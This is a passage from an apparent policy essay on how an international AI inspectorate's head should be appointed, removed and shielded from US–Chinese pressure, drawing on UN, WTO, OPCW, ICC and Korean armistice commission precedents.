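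In 1981, China repeatedly vetoed a third term for UN Secretary-General Kurt Waldheim because it wanted someone from a developing country, while the United States repeatedly vetoed another leading candidate, Salim Ahmed Salim of Tanzania. The Global Observatory's *Avoiding Deadlock in the Selection of a New UN Secretary-General* (2026) recounts that Javier Pérez de Cuéllar emerged as a compromise after 16 rounds of formal voting over six weeks. Opposed pressure at an AI inspectorate would look much like this. A double veto can produce a head, but it favours candidates who have offended neither country, which is a doubtful qualification for someone who will have to report unwelcome facts about both.

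A state sometimes blocks appointments without having a candidate of its own. The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which hears appeals in trade disputes, has seven seats and needs three members for each case. WTO members fill the seats by consensus. The United States accused the body of exceeding its mandate and, from 2017, blocked appointments to vacant seats. In December 2019 the terms of two of the body's last three members ended, leaving too few to hear a new appeal. The consensus rule let the United States bring this about without dismissing anyone, withholding money or winning over an ally.

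The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents and trademarks, chose a new head in 2020 by a vote in which no country had a veto. One of the leading candidates was Wang Binying, a Chinese national and deputy head of the agency. The United States campaigned against her, and in March a committee of 83 member states nominated Daren Tang of Singapore by 55 votes to 28. The appointment was still subject to great-power pressure, but the United States had to win votes from other governments, the contest ended on time with a head from neither power, and China remained in the organisation. WIPO does not inspect anyone, so losing mattered less to China than it would at an AI inspectorate.

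### Rules for ending a deadlock

Neither AI draft provides for an empty post in its article on the institution. The November draft treats a lack of consensus as a decision not to act, so a power can keep the post empty by refusing every candidate. The UN also has no procedure for a year that begins without a Secretary-General (Wagenheim 2026, *UN secretary-general race still undecided after 10 straw polls*). After the tenth straw poll, the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, said the Security Council might have to consider a caretaker.

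A vacancy matters because some tasks belong to the head alone. The Global Observatory lists several at the UN, including appointing senior leaders and submitting the core budget. In an inspectorate, the most important would probably be signing technical findings and sending them to the council. If nobody else may do this, a government that expects a damaging finding can delay it by keeping the post empty.

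A holdover rule keeps the serving head in office until the members choose a successor. It gives a power that dislikes the serving head a reason to compromise, because deadlock keeps that head in place. But a power that finds the head accommodating can keep that head in office by rejecting every successor. The rule therefore needs a time limit, perhaps six months, after which another mechanism takes over.

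It should also operate automatically. Ta Nea reports that diplomats are considering an extension for Guterres. If they follow the most recent precedent, from 1966, the Security Council will first have to recommend it, according to Security Council Report, and any permanent member could veto the recommendation. In 1950, after the Soviet Union vetoed a second term for Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General, the General Assembly extended his term for three years on its own authority, by 46 votes to five with eight abstentions. Lie's supporters claimed that the Assembly was only amending its own 1946 resolution, which had fixed the length of his term. The Soviet Union called the extension illegal.

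Lie resigned in November 1952, before the three years were up, under pressure from both the Soviet Union and the United States. He stayed until his successor arrived five months later, and during those months he let the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) into the UN building to investigate and fingerprint American staff. The Global Observatory suggests that this "lame duck" period may have weakened the office's autonomy. Nobody can know whether a Secretary-General with a secure mandate would have kept the FBI out. But if a head stays on under a rule agreed years earlier, it is harder to claim that one side improvised the extension for its own benefit.

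Automatic succession passes the post to a named deputy instead. The deputy needs the head's full powers, as the UN's experience in 1961 illustrates. After Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash that September, his American executive assistant, Andrew Cordier, informally took charge over Soviet objections. For almost seven weeks, Cordier could not authorise changes to the UN's large military operation in the Congo while fighting continued there. The UN has had a deputy secretary-general since 1998, but it remains unclear whether the deputy may take over when the top post is vacant. A deputy who did so without an appointment would have no legal basis for making decisions reserved to the head.

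The treaty must also settle in advance which deputy takes over if the head leaves. In 2020, the WTO's Director-General left before his term ended, and its rules required the members to choose one of his four deputies as acting head. The United States insisted on the American deputy, others objected, and the members chose nobody. All four deputies stayed on and shared the work until a new Director-General took office in March 2021. An inspectorate could elect its head and first deputy together, in one vote under the same two-thirds rule, because a power that had picked the deputy alone would gain from every deadlock over a new head.

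Choosing the head by lot from a vetted shortlist would give more protection because no government could hold out for a particular person. The Coptic Orthodox Church chooses its pope this way. In 2012 an electoral body voted for three finalists, and a blindfolded boy drew the winner's name. For an inspectorate, an independent panel could approve six candidates, and the United States and China could each strike out one. If the council did not elect one of the remaining four within, say, ninety days, an official would draw a name in public.

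Suppose one of the four candidates would be especially accommodating towards Beijing. Under a consensus rule, China could reject the other three until the council gave in. Under the lottery, waiting would give China only a 25% chance of getting its favourite, and Washington would face the same odds for a favourite of its own. Governments that dislike leaving an important post to chance would have good reason to agree on a candidate before the ninety days ended, so the lottery might be useful mainly as an incentive to reach agreement.

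Choosing the head by lottery also has serious drawbacks. A draw produces an average member of the shortlist instead of the strongest, and a head without majority support may find it harder to resist criticism. States would also compete over who sits on the panel that draws up the shortlist. If the United States and China could jointly choose the panel's members, they could fill the shortlist with accommodating candidates, and any result of the draw would suit them. States would probably accept a lottery more readily as a last resort, after a holdover period, than as the normal method of appointment.

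Deadlock rules help against joint pressure only when other members have a vote. On the September draft's council, the United States and China would need four other members' votes to block a candidate and eight to appoint one. A default rule would make blocking much less useful, because the holdover head, the deputy or the person chosen by lottery would fill the post anyway. On the November draft's two-member council, the two powers would agree on a head who suited them both, so there would be no deadlock to resolve.

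### Access for a head whom a power rejected

One objection to majority voting is that appointing a head against a great power's wishes may prove worthless. The new head would have a title and staff, but inspectors also need visas, escorts, access to equipment and cooperation from site managers, all of which a resentful government can withhold. The UN General Assembly, for example, could extend Trygve Lie's term as Secretary-General over a Soviet veto, but it could not make his position tenable.

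A government that accepts the head may still refuse to admit inspectors. Russia halted inspections under New START, which had no international head to object to. Access probably depends more on whether a government still values the agreement. If the United States kept inspectors out because it disliked the head, China could do the same, and the United States would lose the information it gets from inspections of Chinese data centres. A government has reason to tolerate a head it voted against as long as it values information from inspecting the other side more than getting its way on the appointment. It loses that reason if it believes that its own intelligence services can learn enough, or if it cares more about keeping its own secrets than about learning the other side's.

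Scher and colleagues would make some access to facilities independent of the head. Under their draft, any training run above the lower limit of 10^22 operations needs written approval from inspectors representing the United States and China, who must be present at the facility. Either inspector may withhold approval. Each country could therefore have its own people on site even if it distrusted the head. The other members would benefit less, because they would depend on two governments with their own interests, which might approve each other's runs if both were breaking the agreement.

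A compromise is to give each power a limited number of strikes, as in the lottery described above. Each could exclude the candidate it feared most, but neither could keep refusing candidates until it got its favourite. A strike might remove the best inspector on the list, but a government that had used one would find it harder to claim that the others had imposed a head on it without consulting it. That government might still refuse access, and the head would then have to report the refusal to all members. A veto would make that confrontation less likely, but it might do so by producing a head who had access to every data centre and reported very little.

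## Voting rules for removing the head, and the length of the term

A veto is dangerous in an appointment because it can leave the post empty, but it can protect an honest head from removal because she stays in office if members cannot agree to dismiss her. When governments choose a head, they can only guess whom her findings will hurt, but they usually know by the time someone proposes to dismiss her. Even without a vote, a head who hears that nine of the ten votes needed to dismiss her are ready may respond by delaying a report for another month of analysis.

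These are reasons to make removal harder than appointment. But members must still be able to remove a head who fabricates data or harasses staff, and a high threshold protects such a head as much as an honest one.

### Recall in the two AI drafts

The September draft from If Anyone Builds It requires the same two-thirds majority to recall the Director-General as to appoint one, which is ten votes if all 15 council seats count. The United States or China alone would need nine other members to vote with it, and the two together would need eight of the other 13.

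Six votes would keep the head in office. That should be enough protection when only one power applies pressure, since the other would probably cast one of the six. Pressure from both powers in opposite directions is riskier than it looks, because two governments that want different findings may still agree to remove the head and postpone their dispute over a successor. If the two powers work together, they would need eight partners to remove the head. That many would be hard to find, but a government that resists one power usually counts on some help from the other, which would not be available here.

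The November draft by Scher and colleagues requires consensus for all "proactive" decisions of its two-member council. The draft does not define the word, but a recall changes the existing position and so presumably qualifies. Neither power could then dismiss the head without the other's agreement. This is better protection against one-sided pressure than the September draft offers, but if one power wanted the head out, her job would depend on the other's refusal. Beijing, for example, might agree to a dismissal that Washington wanted in return for looser controls on chip exports. If both agreed, they could dismiss her in one meeting, and no other member would have a vote because the draft has no plenary body.

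A head who is safe from dismissal may still be powerless, because each council member can also veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues would let that body pause a training run that shows worrying capabilities and decide which training techniques developers may use. The United States or China could veto a pause that affected one of its own companies, and would then have little need to dismiss the head. It is also unclear whether sending a technical finding to the other parties counts as a decision that members can veto, so the treaty should state that it does not.

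Neither draft's article on the institution requires the council to state grounds for a recall, give notice or hear the head's defence.

### Whose votes count

In March 2002 the United States asked the OPCW's Executive Council to support a motion of no confidence in Director-General José Bustani. Seventeen members voted in favour, five voted against and 18 abstained. The motion failed because it needed two-thirds of the council's whole membership, or 28 of 41. A month later the United States proposed his dismissal to a special session of the Conference of the States Parties, where it needed only two-thirds of the members present and voting. The OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002) records 48 votes in favour, seven against and 43 abstentions. Abstentions did not count as votes, so the dismissal needed only 37 votes and passed. Under a rule requiring two-thirds of all 145 members,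 it would have needed 97.

Under the Conference's rule, which excludes abstentions, the March motion would also have passed, with 17 of 22 votes. Many governments abstain because they want neither to offend a powerful state nor to condemn someone whose guilt they doubt. Their abstentions protect the head if the rule counts all members, but they made it easier to dismiss him in April 2002 because the rule left them out.

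The ICC's removal of Karim Khan, by 82 votes to 13 with 15 abstentions among 125 members, is a useful comparison.

| Rule | Needed to remove Bustani (48 in favour) | Needed to remove Khan (82 in favour) |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of votes for and against | 37: removed | 64: removed |
| Two-thirds, with abstentions counted | 66: stays | 74: removed |
| More than half of all members | 73: stays | 63: removed |
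| Two-thirds of all members | 97: stays | 84: stays |

Requiring two-thirds of all members to vote for removal is too strict for a large plenary, because every absent state in effect votes to keep the head. Under that rule, Khan would have stayed in office by two votes, although his opponents outnumbered his supporters by more than six to one. A more reasonable rule would require the votes of more than half of all members and two-thirds of the votes cast. The first requirement would prevent dismissal by a small minority, and the second would prevent dismissal by a bare majority in a divided assembly.

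Requiring two-thirds of all seats to dismiss the head is workable on a council of 15, where attendance should be nearly complete. But the September draft does not make clear, for recalls or appointments, whether the required share is of all seats or only of votes cast. If only votes for and against counted and seven members abstained, six votes could dismiss the head, and the United States and China would need four partners instead of eight. Specifying "ten votes in favour" would remove the ambiguity for recalls, as it would for appointments.

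The list of eligible voters can also change. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Special session of the Assembly on disciplinary proceedings involving an elected official*, 11 ICC members had lost their votes over unpaid contributions when the Khan session opened. The Assembly restored the vote to those that had asked for a waiver. The majority against Khan was too large for this to change the result. In a closer contest, a rich government could pay the arrears of friendly states just before the vote, so an inspectorate should freeze the list on the day someone files the motion.

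### Renewal as a quiet form of removal

Both AI drafts give the head a four-year term, renewable once. Neither sets a separate rule for renewal, so it would presumably need the same majority as an appointment. Under the September draft, dismissing the head would then take ten votes, but refusing her a second term would take only six.

Suppose the head reports an undeclared training run in the United States in her third year. Washington would need nine partners to dismiss her, but if it waited a year, it would need only five to block her renewal. The United States and China together would need four more. The governments blocking her renewal could say they preferred someone new, without accusing her of anything. Under the November draft, either power could block renewal alone, so the protection that one power gives the head against the other would end after four years.

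A head who wants a second term has to think about reappointment well before the vote. Even if she never suppresses a finding, she may choose milder wording or inspect the less awkward site first, and outsiders would struggle to detect this. A holdover rule would help her only during the few months she stays on after her term ends.

The OPCW's head also serves four years, renewable once. All the members, including the United States, had voted for Bustani's second term two years before his dismissal, according to Mother Jones (2002). By 2002 he could not be renewed again, so the United States had to remove him openly, in a campaign that lasted nearly three months, according to Brugger (2002). This is only one case, but it fits the idea that states can use the prospect of renewal to control the head.

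The alternative is a single, longer term, like that of the ICC's prosecutor, who serves nine years and cannot stand again. A seven-year term for the head of an inspectorate would be close to the eight years that a renewed head would serve under either draft, and would avoid the renewal vote midway.

A single seven-year term has drawbacks. Members who choose badly must keep the head for seven years instead of four, unless she does something that justifies dismissal. The United States and China would also fight harder over a longer appointment, and might insist on a veto. AI will change a great deal in seven years, although this matters less for a head who manages specialists than for the specialists. A single term also would not end her hopes of another international post.

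On balance, a single term seems better for an inspectorate, because a mediocre head does less harm than one who is habitually cautious towards the two states that most need inspecting. But this holds only if members have a workable procedure for removing a head for misconduct, since a corrupt head could otherwise stay for all seven years.

### Grounds for dismissal and prior review

Bustani challenged his dismissal before the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. In July 2003 the tribunal called the American allegations "extremely vague" and the dismissal "unlawful", the American newspaper Sun Journal reported. By then his successor, Rogelio Pfirter, had held the post for almost a year. The ruling may have made other governments more careful, but it came much too late to protect Bustani while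 he was in office.

A treaty could list the permitted grounds for removal: serious misconduct, fabricating or suppressing data, taking instructions from a government, and lasting incapacity. It could also state that the content of a technical finding is never a ground. An accusing government would then have to allege something that evidence can contradict. A list still will not stop a determined power, because anyone who has managed several hundred staff has made some decisions that look like mismanagement. The list matters less than who decides whether the charge is true and whether they decide before the vote.

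The ICC has rules of this kind. Jimenez Martinez and Vasiliev (2026), in *Removing the ICC Prosecutor?*, describe the procedure they believe governed Khan's case. Three judicial experts assess the evidence. The Bureau, a group of 21 member states that steers the Assembly, then makes a recommendation, and must give legal reasons if it departs from the experts' view. The Assembly decides whether the material establishes serious misconduct, by consensus or, failing that, by two-thirds of those present and voting. It votes on removal only if it finds serious misconduct, and removal takes the votes of 63 of the 125 members. If the Assembly finds lesser misconduct, the prosecutor faces a reprimand and a financial penalty, and if it finds none, the case ends.

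Voting separately on misconduct and removal keeps governments from confusing whether the prosecutor did wrong with whether removing him would be convenient. A government might believe that the charge is unproven but that the prosecutor has become a liability. With separate votes, it should vote no on misconduct, and if enough others do the same, there is no vote on removal. A single vote would let it vote to remove him without deciding whether he did anything wrong.

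### The proceedings against Karim Khan

Khan's case tested these rules while the United States was attacking his office. UN investigators spent about a year examining the allegation of sexual misconduct, which he denies, and the three experts then reviewed their report. Khan's lawyer, Tayab Ali, says that none of the investigators' 137 findings was that misconduct had occurred. He also says that on 9 March 2026 the experts unanimously found that the report did not establish any misconduct (Alacaci and Guldogan, 2026, *War crimes court votes to remove prosecutor Karim Khan*).

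The Bureau disagreed and voted 15 to four, with two abstentions, to continue, according to the news site Middle East Eye. In June it suspended Khan and referred the case to the Assembly. According to documents cited in WXXI News' *ICC member states vote to remove chief prosecutor Karim Khan* (2026), he had a sexual relationship with the woman and tried to stop her from pursuing her allegations.

The diplomats and judges may have disagreed because the investigation was weak. Kenneth Roth, the former head of Human Rights Watch, told Justice Info (2026), a news site on international justice, that the investigation "didn't make clear factual findings". If investigators mainly record two conflicting accounts, judges can reasonably conclude that the report proves nothing, while diplomats who read the same evidence believe the complainant. Apparently nobody who questioned both people also had to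 decide whom to believe. An inspectorate's panel should hear the witnesses itself and settle the disputed facts.

The ICC's members also changed the rules during the case. Jimenez Martinez and Vasiliev list amendments to two sets of rules, and an outside investigation that had no basis in the court's statute. Khan's lawyers say that the Assembly replaced the separate two-thirds vote on misconduct with a single motion requiring an absolute majority, and barred both Khan and his lawyers from addressing it. UN News quotes the Assembly president announcing one majority of 82 for both the misconduct and the removal, which fits their account of the vote. Early in the session, Sierra Leone tried and failed to make removal harder.

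A separate vote on misconduct would probably not have kept Khan in office. With the same turnout, at least 19 of the 82 governments would have had to vote no. But because there was only one motion, nobody can know how many of them thought the charge was proven. *Before the Assembly*, an article published by the legal website Just Security shortly before the vote, argued that Khan should not return to his duties and that improvised procedures had harmed the complainant, Khan and the court.

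Pressure from Washington or Israel may explain some of the votes to continue, but it is unlikely to explain the whole majority. Khan was already under US sanctions, and about a week before the vote Washington announced a campaign to dismantle the court. Ezequiel Jimenez Martinez told Justice Info that Israel had apparently lobbied governments in the last weeks. But the 15 Bureau members that voted to continue included Brazil and Belgium, both critics of Israel's conduct in Gaza.

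Pressure can also suppress a genuine complaint. Prospect's *Donald Trump versus the ICC* recounts that the complainant, a lawyer who believed in the court's work, hesitated to come forward because she feared that its enemies would exploit her account. If an inspectorate suspended misconduct cases whenever a state was attacking it, staff in her position could not have their complaints heard until the attack ended. The head would also be immune for as long as a powerful government remained hostile, which could easily be a whole term.

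Removing Khan did not ease American pressure on the court. Prothom Alo's *International Criminal Court members dismiss prosecutor Khan over sexual misconduct allegation* reports that a State Department spokesman called him "only one small cog" and said the decision would not affect American plans. The sanctions on the whole court followed in October. The United States objected mainly to the investigations and warrants, and only judges can withdraw a warrant. Members of an inspectorate who remove its head to placate a great power can expect a similar result if the finding still stands.

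Khan's lawyers promised to challenge the removal. Jimenez Martinez and Vasiliev doubt that the ILO tribunal, whose case law concerns ordinary employment, can reverse a political decision by a plenary of states. Reinstatement might also be impractical by the time the tribunal ruled. According to Europa Press' *La Asamblea de Estados Parte inicia el proceso*, nominations for his successor close on 31 January 2027 and the election is due in December 2027, about 17 months after the removal.

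Members can probably judge misconduct fairly while a state is attacking the office, but only if they have settled the procedure beforehand. An inspectorate could appoint a standing list of perhaps 15 judges, none of them American or Chinese, and draw three by lot for each case. Changes to the rules should apply only to later complaints. The panel should publish a summary of its decision and reasons that protects the complainant's privacy. Sergey Vasiliev, a professor of international law, points out that the public has seen the evidence against Khan only through leaks, so outsiders cannot assess the decision.

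If members could dismiss a head only after judges had found misconduct, Khan would have stayed in office, assuming his lawyers describe the experts' conclusion correctly. In case the judges are wrong, an inspectorate could let the council send a case back once, with written reasons, to a new panel drawn from the same list. If that panel also found no misconduct, the head would stay.

### Secret ballots and delayed dismissal

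The OPCW dismissed Bustani in an open roll-call vote, and its report names every government. The ICC removed Khan by secret ballot. An open vote lets citizens and other members hold a government responsible for its vote, but it also lets a powerful state check whether the governments it has threatened or paid voted as they promised.

An open final vote is preferable for appointments because the main danger is anonymous blocking. In a dismissal, governments are more likely to be pressured to vote yes, so a secret ballot is safer. If the United States and China collect eight promises on a council of 15, they expect ten votes for recall with their own. If they get nine, they know that one government broke its promise, but all eight can deny it. Secrecy would also let a government abandon an honest head without answering for it, which is another reason to require a finding of misconduct before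 any vote.

Delay could also protect the head. When an OPCW member requests a vote on a matter of substance, the chair must wait 24 hours and try to reach consensus, according to the disarmament blog The Trench. Delegates can consult their governments in that time, but they can hardly examine evidence. At the ICC, a removal takes effect immediately. An inspectorate could delay a dismissal for 60 days so that a tribunal could check whether the members had followed the procedure. The tribunal would need a binding deadline, because the ILO tribunal took about 15 months to decide Bustani's case.

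The council would have to suspend an accused head during those 60 days, because a guilty one should not have access to the files and power over the witnesses. But suspension gives a hostile government part of what it wants. Khan was away from his duties for 14 months before the vote, first voluntarily and then under suspension. While he was away, his two deputies ran the office and the warrants stayed in force. An inspectorate would need the same continuity, so the deputy should have full authority from the first day of a suspension to sign technical findings and send them to the members, including any finding about the government that made the accusation.

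## Equal seats for each side: the supervisory commission in Korea

The voting rules for a head work only if rival governments can eventually agree on one person. A parity commission, a supervisory body in which each side of a conflict chooses the same number of members, doesn't require that agreement. If neither side trusts anyone the other calls neutral, each can still trust the members it chose, and both should believe a report that all the members sign.

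Giving each side equal seats removes the most obvious target for pressure, because there is no single head to dismiss, detain or put under sanctions. But it also leaves nobody to break a tie. The Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission, which the two sides in the Korean War created in 1953, is a useful test of this design for an AI inspectorate because the United States and China were on opposite sides of that war.

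### How the commission worked

The UN Command, an American-led force from 16 countries, fought alongside South Korea against North Korea and China. During the armistice talks it asked for unrestricted mutual inspections, so that neither side could rearm in secret. The northern side refused, and in December 1951 it proposed inspections by neutral countries, only at agreed ports of entry. The UN Command then nominated Sweden, Switzerland and Norway, while the northern side nominated Poland, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union (Zala, Steiner and Bär 2023, *Die Schweiz und die NNSC*). The UN Command would not accept the Soviet Union as a neutral. In May 1952 the two sides agreed on two countries each, dropping the Soviet Union and Norway.

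A country counted as neutral if its combat forces had not fought in Korea, so Poland and Czechoslovakia qualified even though both were Soviet satellites. The Swiss foreign minister, Max Petitpierre, told the cabinet that Switzerland would be one side's neutral, but his government later told Washington that its delegates would act for both sides.

The commission supervised compliance with two paragraphs of the armistice. Paragraph 13(c) banned troop reinforcements but let each side bring in up to 35,000 soldiers a month as one-for-one replacements. Paragraph 13(d) banned additional combat aircraft, armoured vehicles, weapons and ammunition. Either side could replace a lost or worn-out item only with one of the same type and effectiveness. Replacement troops and equipment had to enter through one of five ports in the North or five in the South, and each side had to report every shipment.

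*The Korean War Armistice Agreement* (1953) provided for 20 inspection teams, with one at each of ten ports and ten mobile teams in reserve. Each team had at least four officers, half from countries chosen by one side and half from countries chosen by the other. Either side could ask for a mobile team to investigate a suspected violation elsewhere. The inspectors could check weapons but not examine secret designs, and AI developers would probably demand a similar restriction to protect their models.

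The commission had four members, one each from Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia. It could act only when equal numbers of each side's nominees were present, so either pair could stop its work by staying away. The agreement contains no voting rule, but in practice a two-two split meant no decision. Poland and Czechoslovakia voted together, so whenever Switzerland abstained, they outvoted Sweden two to one. According to Zala and colleagues, the Swiss therefore felt obliged to side with Sweden and came to look like advocates of one party.

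The supervisory commission reported to the Military Armistice Commission, which had five officers from each side and no chair, and which settled violations by negotiation. The armistice commission received the inspection teams' reports without delay, even before translation, but could not take final action on a report until the supervisory commission had evaluated it. An inspector who disagreed with his team could submit his own report, which counted "as information only". Both sides could therefore learn what inspectors saw even when the inspectors disagreed, but an agreed finding needed votes from both pairs, and a compliance judgment needed the accused side's consent.

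### Split reports and blocked inspections

The commission first met on 1 August 1953. The northern side asked it to find out whether the UN Command was obstructing North Korean Red Cross delegates at three prison camps in the South. A team with officers from all four countries investigated, but within weeks of that first meeting the members had failed to agree on the outcome, and they sent no joint report (Jonsson 2006, *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC*).

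In October the UN Command asked for an inspection of Uiju airfield in the North. It had intelligence that North Korea had brought in jet fighters, hidden in transport containers, since the armistice. The Polish and Czechoslovak members argued that a side could refuse a mobile team, and they delayed the team's departure through several meetings. The team eventually went and found no containers. The Swiss member asked for the flight log to check whether the fighters at the base had been there since the war, but the base commander refused to show it. The Czechoslovaks then proposed reporting that the aircraft had been there during the war. Sweden and Switzerland would not sign, so again there was no joint report.

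Equal seats were part of the problem at Uiju, because they delayed the team and kept the commission from reporting even what it had seen. But the log was probably the most important evidence, and a majority vote would not have made the base commander hand it over.

Elsewhere in the North, the lack of access alone made inspections useless. Teams had to announce their checks two hours ahead and could not see original shipping documents. At Manpo, on the Chinese border, they checked about four trains a week, and the contents always matched North Korea's declarations exactly. At Sinuiju railway station, an inspection party of about 30 people found many boxes of apples. Sven Grafström, who led the Swedish delegation, thought effective control would take at least a hundred or so inspection sites instead of five on each side.

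Inspections in the South began better, and teams could observe large troop rotations, but Grafström found the UN Command notoriously careless with its reports on weapons. From April 1954 the southern side also stopped showing original documents and let teams inspect troop rotations only if they applied first. South Korea, which had not signed the armistice, never regarded the commission as neutral. Around New Year 1955 its police chief encouraged the Polish and Czechoslovak members to leave because he could not guarantee their safety. That August, American soldiers used tear gas to stop demonstrators from storming an inspectors' compound.

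### The end of inspections and of the weapons limit

In early 1955 the American general in charge of the UN Command recommended dissolving the commission and cancelling the bans on reinforcement, by unilateral declaration if necessary. The Defense Department supported him, but the State Department considered this politically and legally undesirable, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of the Army to the Commander in Chief* (1955).

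Washington tried to persuade Sweden and Switzerland to resign instead. Both refused to leave on American terms, although the Swedish member, General Paul Mohn, had called for the commission's abolition in April 1954 and the Swiss had never expected an open-ended task. Zala and colleagues explain that the commission would have had to record a breach if the United States rearmed, so its disappearance would have spared Washington the blame. Switzerland had hesitated to join for fear of compromising its neutrality, but it now stayed to show that it was neutral.

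The nominees' refusal is the best evidence in this case that nominees can resist the side that chose them. It also forced the United States to end the inspections openly and in its own name. On 31 May 1956 the UN Command announced that it was suspending the rules on inspection in the South. It pointed out that it had filed 1,969 reports on weapons shipments, while the northern side had filed 162, none of which mentioned aircraft. These figures are suspicious but prove little, since a side that imports less also has less to report. The UN Command did not mention its own restrictions on inspectors. The commission unanimously agreed to withdraw its teams for the time being, and by 12 June they had left the ports on both sides.

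The weapons limit lasted another year. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, January 6, 1956* (1956) records American officials discussing new tanks and artillery that paragraph 13(d) was keeping out of Korea, including an atomic cannon. According to a later American memorandum, published by the State Department, only a sharp communist build-up would require suspending the paragraph, and none was under way. The situation may have changed after that, but American officials were clearly interested in the new weapons before any such change.

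On 21 June 1957 the UN Command suspended paragraph 13(d) until the military balance had been restored and the other side had shown its "willingness to comply", according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. American nuclear-armed missiles and atomic cannons arrived in South Korea in January 1958. Jonsson regards the earlier suspension of inspections as a violation because the armistice allowed amendments only by mutual agreement, and the same reasoning applies to the suspension of paragraph 13(d).

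Poland and Czechoslovakia wanted the commission to condemn the UN Command's decision to suspend the weapons limit. Sweden and Switzerland replied that the question lay outside the commission's mandate, and that a body acting for both sides had to be united on such a matter. The members could not agree, and the commission took no position, even though it had been created to supervise that limit. The UN Command had announced the suspension itself, so lack of access cannot explain the commission's silence.

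### When neither side wanted the limit enforced

The Korean case came closest to joint pressure between 1954 and 1957. Each side obstructed inspections on its own territory and was unwilling to let the weapons limit in paragraph 13(d) constrain it, though the two did not plan this together. North Korea and China publicly defended the paragraph, but James Lee, a former adviser to the UN Command, cites strong evidence that North Korea brought in military aircraft away from the agreed ports. Lee had worked for one of the parties, however, and American officials in 1955 found such violations hard to prove. Without findings from the commission, the UN Command could not establish the breaches it gave as its reason for rearming.

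No outsider could object effectively, because the two sides had chosen all the members and shared the costs, and the commission reported to a body of their own officers. Sweden complained at the UN in December 1954, but mainly that a small country could not continue indefinitely with a task its inspectors were unable to perform.

Once inspections had stopped, both sides wanted to keep the commission. Northern officers told the Swedes that it was the only obstacle to a new war. The southern side, now free to rearm, feared that dissolving it would give the North a propaganda victory. South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, had demanded the inspectors' departure in 1955, but in 1959 he publicly recognised the work of Sweden and Switzerland. An organisation can evidently survive pressure from both sides by no longer constraining them, so the survival of an AI inspectorate would not show that its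 findings were protected from that pressure.

An AI commission with equal seats for the United States and China would be similarly weak if both countries wanted to exceed a limit on training. If they chose all the members and received all the reports, the middle powers would have no vote and no evidence to support a complaint.

### A channel between the sides

The commission's defenders have a better case for its work after the inspections ended. Its main formal task was then to evaluate the troop reports that the two sides still supplied. The UN Command no longer reported on weapons, and Poland and Czechoslovakia at first refused to leave them out, but they eventually signed the reports for August to October 1957. The four members could therefore agree on some facts, but these were figures that each side had supplied about itself and that inspectors could no longer check.

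The commission also gave the two sides an indirect way to communicate. After North Korea seized the American ship USS Pueblo in January 1968, the heads of the Polish and Czechoslovak delegations tried to mediate through their contacts with the North's senior armistice officer. Zala and colleagues credit the commission with helping to prevent escalation in this period, but their volume, which the Swiss defence ministry helped fund, does not show how much the mediation contributed. The negotiations over the ship took 11 months and ended only when the United States signed a statement written by North Korea accepting full responsibility. The commission had no direct part in the 1976 crisis, in which two American officers were killed in a dispute over pruning a tree.

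In 1970, the head of the Swiss delegation did correct the side that had nominated his country, though on a smaller matter. American guards near the commission's meeting place had begun carrying automatic weapons, which the armistice rules did not allow there. He insisted that they return to their previous weapons at once, because tolerating the breach would have cast doubt on Swiss neutrality.

The arrangement broke down after Czechoslovakia and Poland, which represented North Korea's side, abandoned communism and lost North Korea's confidence. North Korea was already boycotting a separate body, the Military Armistice Commission, because a South Korean general had become the UN Command's senior member there in 1991. China withdrew from that body in 1994. North Korea expelled the Czechoslovak delegation to the supervisory commission in April 1993, after Czechoslovakia had split in two, and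 the Polish one in early 1995. The expulsions left the supervisory commission unable to take valid decisions. A rule intended to stop either side from outnumbering the other had allowed North Korea to disable the commission by removing its own side's delegates.

Sweden and Switzerland still keep delegations at Panmunjom, the truce site on the border, each with five people in 2023. They meet weekly, monitor troop levels in the South and observe American and South Korean military exercises. They may also interview North Koreans who cross the border, to learn whether they want to return. Polish delegates occasionally join the meetings, travelling through South Korea. The commission has no contact with North Korea, so it now observes only one side. Its presence mainly signals that the armistice remains in force.

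### How far the Korean experience applies to AI

Equal seats only partly explain the Korean commission's failure, so that failure does not by itself show that an AI inspectorate with equal American and Chinese seats would fail too. Equal seats clearly caused the delay at Uiju and the silence of 1957. But the inspectors saw much more in the South in 1953 than they did after April 1954, because their access changed while the distribution of seats stayed the same. A fifth member with a casting vote could have produced more reports, but would not have given the inspectors access to shipping documents.

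The conclusion also depends on each side's nominees voting as a bloc, as Poland and Czechoslovakia did. Sweden and Switzerland were more independent, but they often had to vote together because the other two always did. One disciplined pair was therefore enough to divide the commission. For an AI inspectorate, each power could be allowed to reject some of the other's nominees, much as the UN Command rejected the Soviet Union. The United States might then exclude China's closest partners, and China might exclude some American allies. The remaining countries would probably be more independent, but each power would also have less reason to regard its half of the commission as its own.

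Another premise is that AI inspectors would be as easy to obstruct as the Korean teams, which depended almost entirely on what their hosts showed them. AI inspectors could find many large data centres from outside, but they would need access to learn what the chips were doing, and a government could obstruct that access much as North Korea did at Uiju.

The last premise is that both powers would want to escape the limit. Nobody can know this in advance, but paragraph 13(d) shows how a limit can give a side reason to. It allowed only replacements of the same type, so a side that obeyed it was left with increasingly obsolete forces, and changing it required the other side's consent. Limits on AI training could become outdated much faster as chips and methods improve. A government that believed it was falling behind under an old limit would have the same motive the UN Command had in 1957. Letting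 a technical body update the limits, as Scher and colleagues propose, would reduce this danger only if neither power vetoed the change.

If the founders of an AI inspectorate choose equal seats, they should decide beforehand what happens in a tie, since the most important votes will often end in one. The accused side's nominees can block an inspection if it needs majority approval, but the other side's nominees can guarantee it if only a majority can stop it. The Chemical Weapons Convention takes the second approach when one member demands an inspection of another, and requires three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council to stop it. A hostile government could abuse such a rule by demanding constant inspections, so the treaty would need a cap. The Korean armistice had a cap that stopped either side from claiming more than half of the mobile teams at a time.

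Findings need a similar rule. The treaty could require every inspector to sign a list of measurements, such as chip counts and power readings, before anyone discusses what they mean. If the members then split, each side could publish its own interpretation with the same list attached. At Uiju, such a list would have recorded the number of fighters at the base and the commander's refusal to produce the flight log.

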